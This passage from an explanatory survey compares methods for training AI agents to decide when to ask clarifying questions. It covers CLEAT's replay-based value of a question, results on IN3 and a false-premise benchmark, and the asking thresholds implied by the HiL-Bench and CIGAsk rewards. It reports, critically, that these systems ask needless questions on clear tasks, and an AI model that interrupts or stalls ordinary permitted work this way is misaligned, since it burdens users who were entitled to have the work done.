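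### Comparing asking with carrying on

As the vehicle-planning benchmark showed, an answer can be informative without changing what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an agent on how much a question improves the task's result, instead of how much it reveals about the user.

CLEAT measures a question's value by having the agent complete the task with and without asking it first. The agent makes five attempts from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In two attempts, it proceeds without asking anything. In two others, it first asks the question that a small model, the controller, predicts will be most useful. In the fifth, it first asks a different question.

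value of a question = average score after asking − average score when the agent proceeds

If the attempts that start with a question average 0.7 and the others average 0.4, the question's value is 0.3. The agent may still ask its own questions when it proceeds, so this difference measures only what the extra question adds. The results train the controller to predict the value of questions and the agent to choose questions and use the answers. This cycle repeats because a question's value changes as the agent learns. In the finished system, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent continue.

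This is close to the earlier calculation of the value of information, except that it measures what the current agent would gain, not what a perfect decision-maker would, so an answer that the agent ignores has no value.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, and tested it on several benchmarks, including IN3, which mixes vague instructions with fully specified ones. On IN3, the trained model asked a question on 85.6% of the vague tasks. Its judgment accuracy, the share of all tasks on which it correctly asked or went ahead, was 83.95%, compared with 65.74% for the untrained model and 66.05% for a model trained only on the outcomes of its attempts.

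Those figures also imply that the system asked needless questions on more than 16% of clear tasks. Overall accuracy is an average of the results on vague and clear tasks. Since it is lower than the 85.6% for vague tasks, accuracy on clear tasks must be below 83.95%.

Another of the benchmarks contains requests based on a false premise. It is the closest of these tests to the case of a missing target, because a user who asks an agent to delete a database that no longer exists also believes something false. CLEAT raised the share of tasks in which the system resolved every false premise before answering, but only from 41% to 51%.

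CLEAT's training method requires replaying the same conversation from the same point, which is hard to do with real people. All three methods were tested only with simulated users, who don't get tired of questions.

### How many needless questions to accept

Every reward for asking implies how many needless questions the developer will accept for each useful one. The HiL-Bench training described earlier rewarded a relevant question three times as much as it penalised an irrelevant one. Leaving aside the effect on the final result, asking therefore increases the agent's expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant.

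CIGAsk's bonus leans towards asking too. If a query has probability p of being ambiguous, the average bonuses are:

Asking: 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p)

Answering without asking: −0.3p

Asking is better when p is above one third, so the bonus alone can favour asking even when the query is probably clear. If the model also earned 0.3 for answering a clear query directly, the threshold would rise to one half. CLEAT applies no penalty for questions unless the benchmark sets one, so its controller will interrupt the user for any predicted improvement, however small.

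A low threshold for asking makes sense before an agent permanently deletes something but is irritating before it renames a file. CIGAsk applies the same bonus in both cases, so a developer who wants a model to treat them differently would have to vary the bonus with the harm a wrong guess could do.
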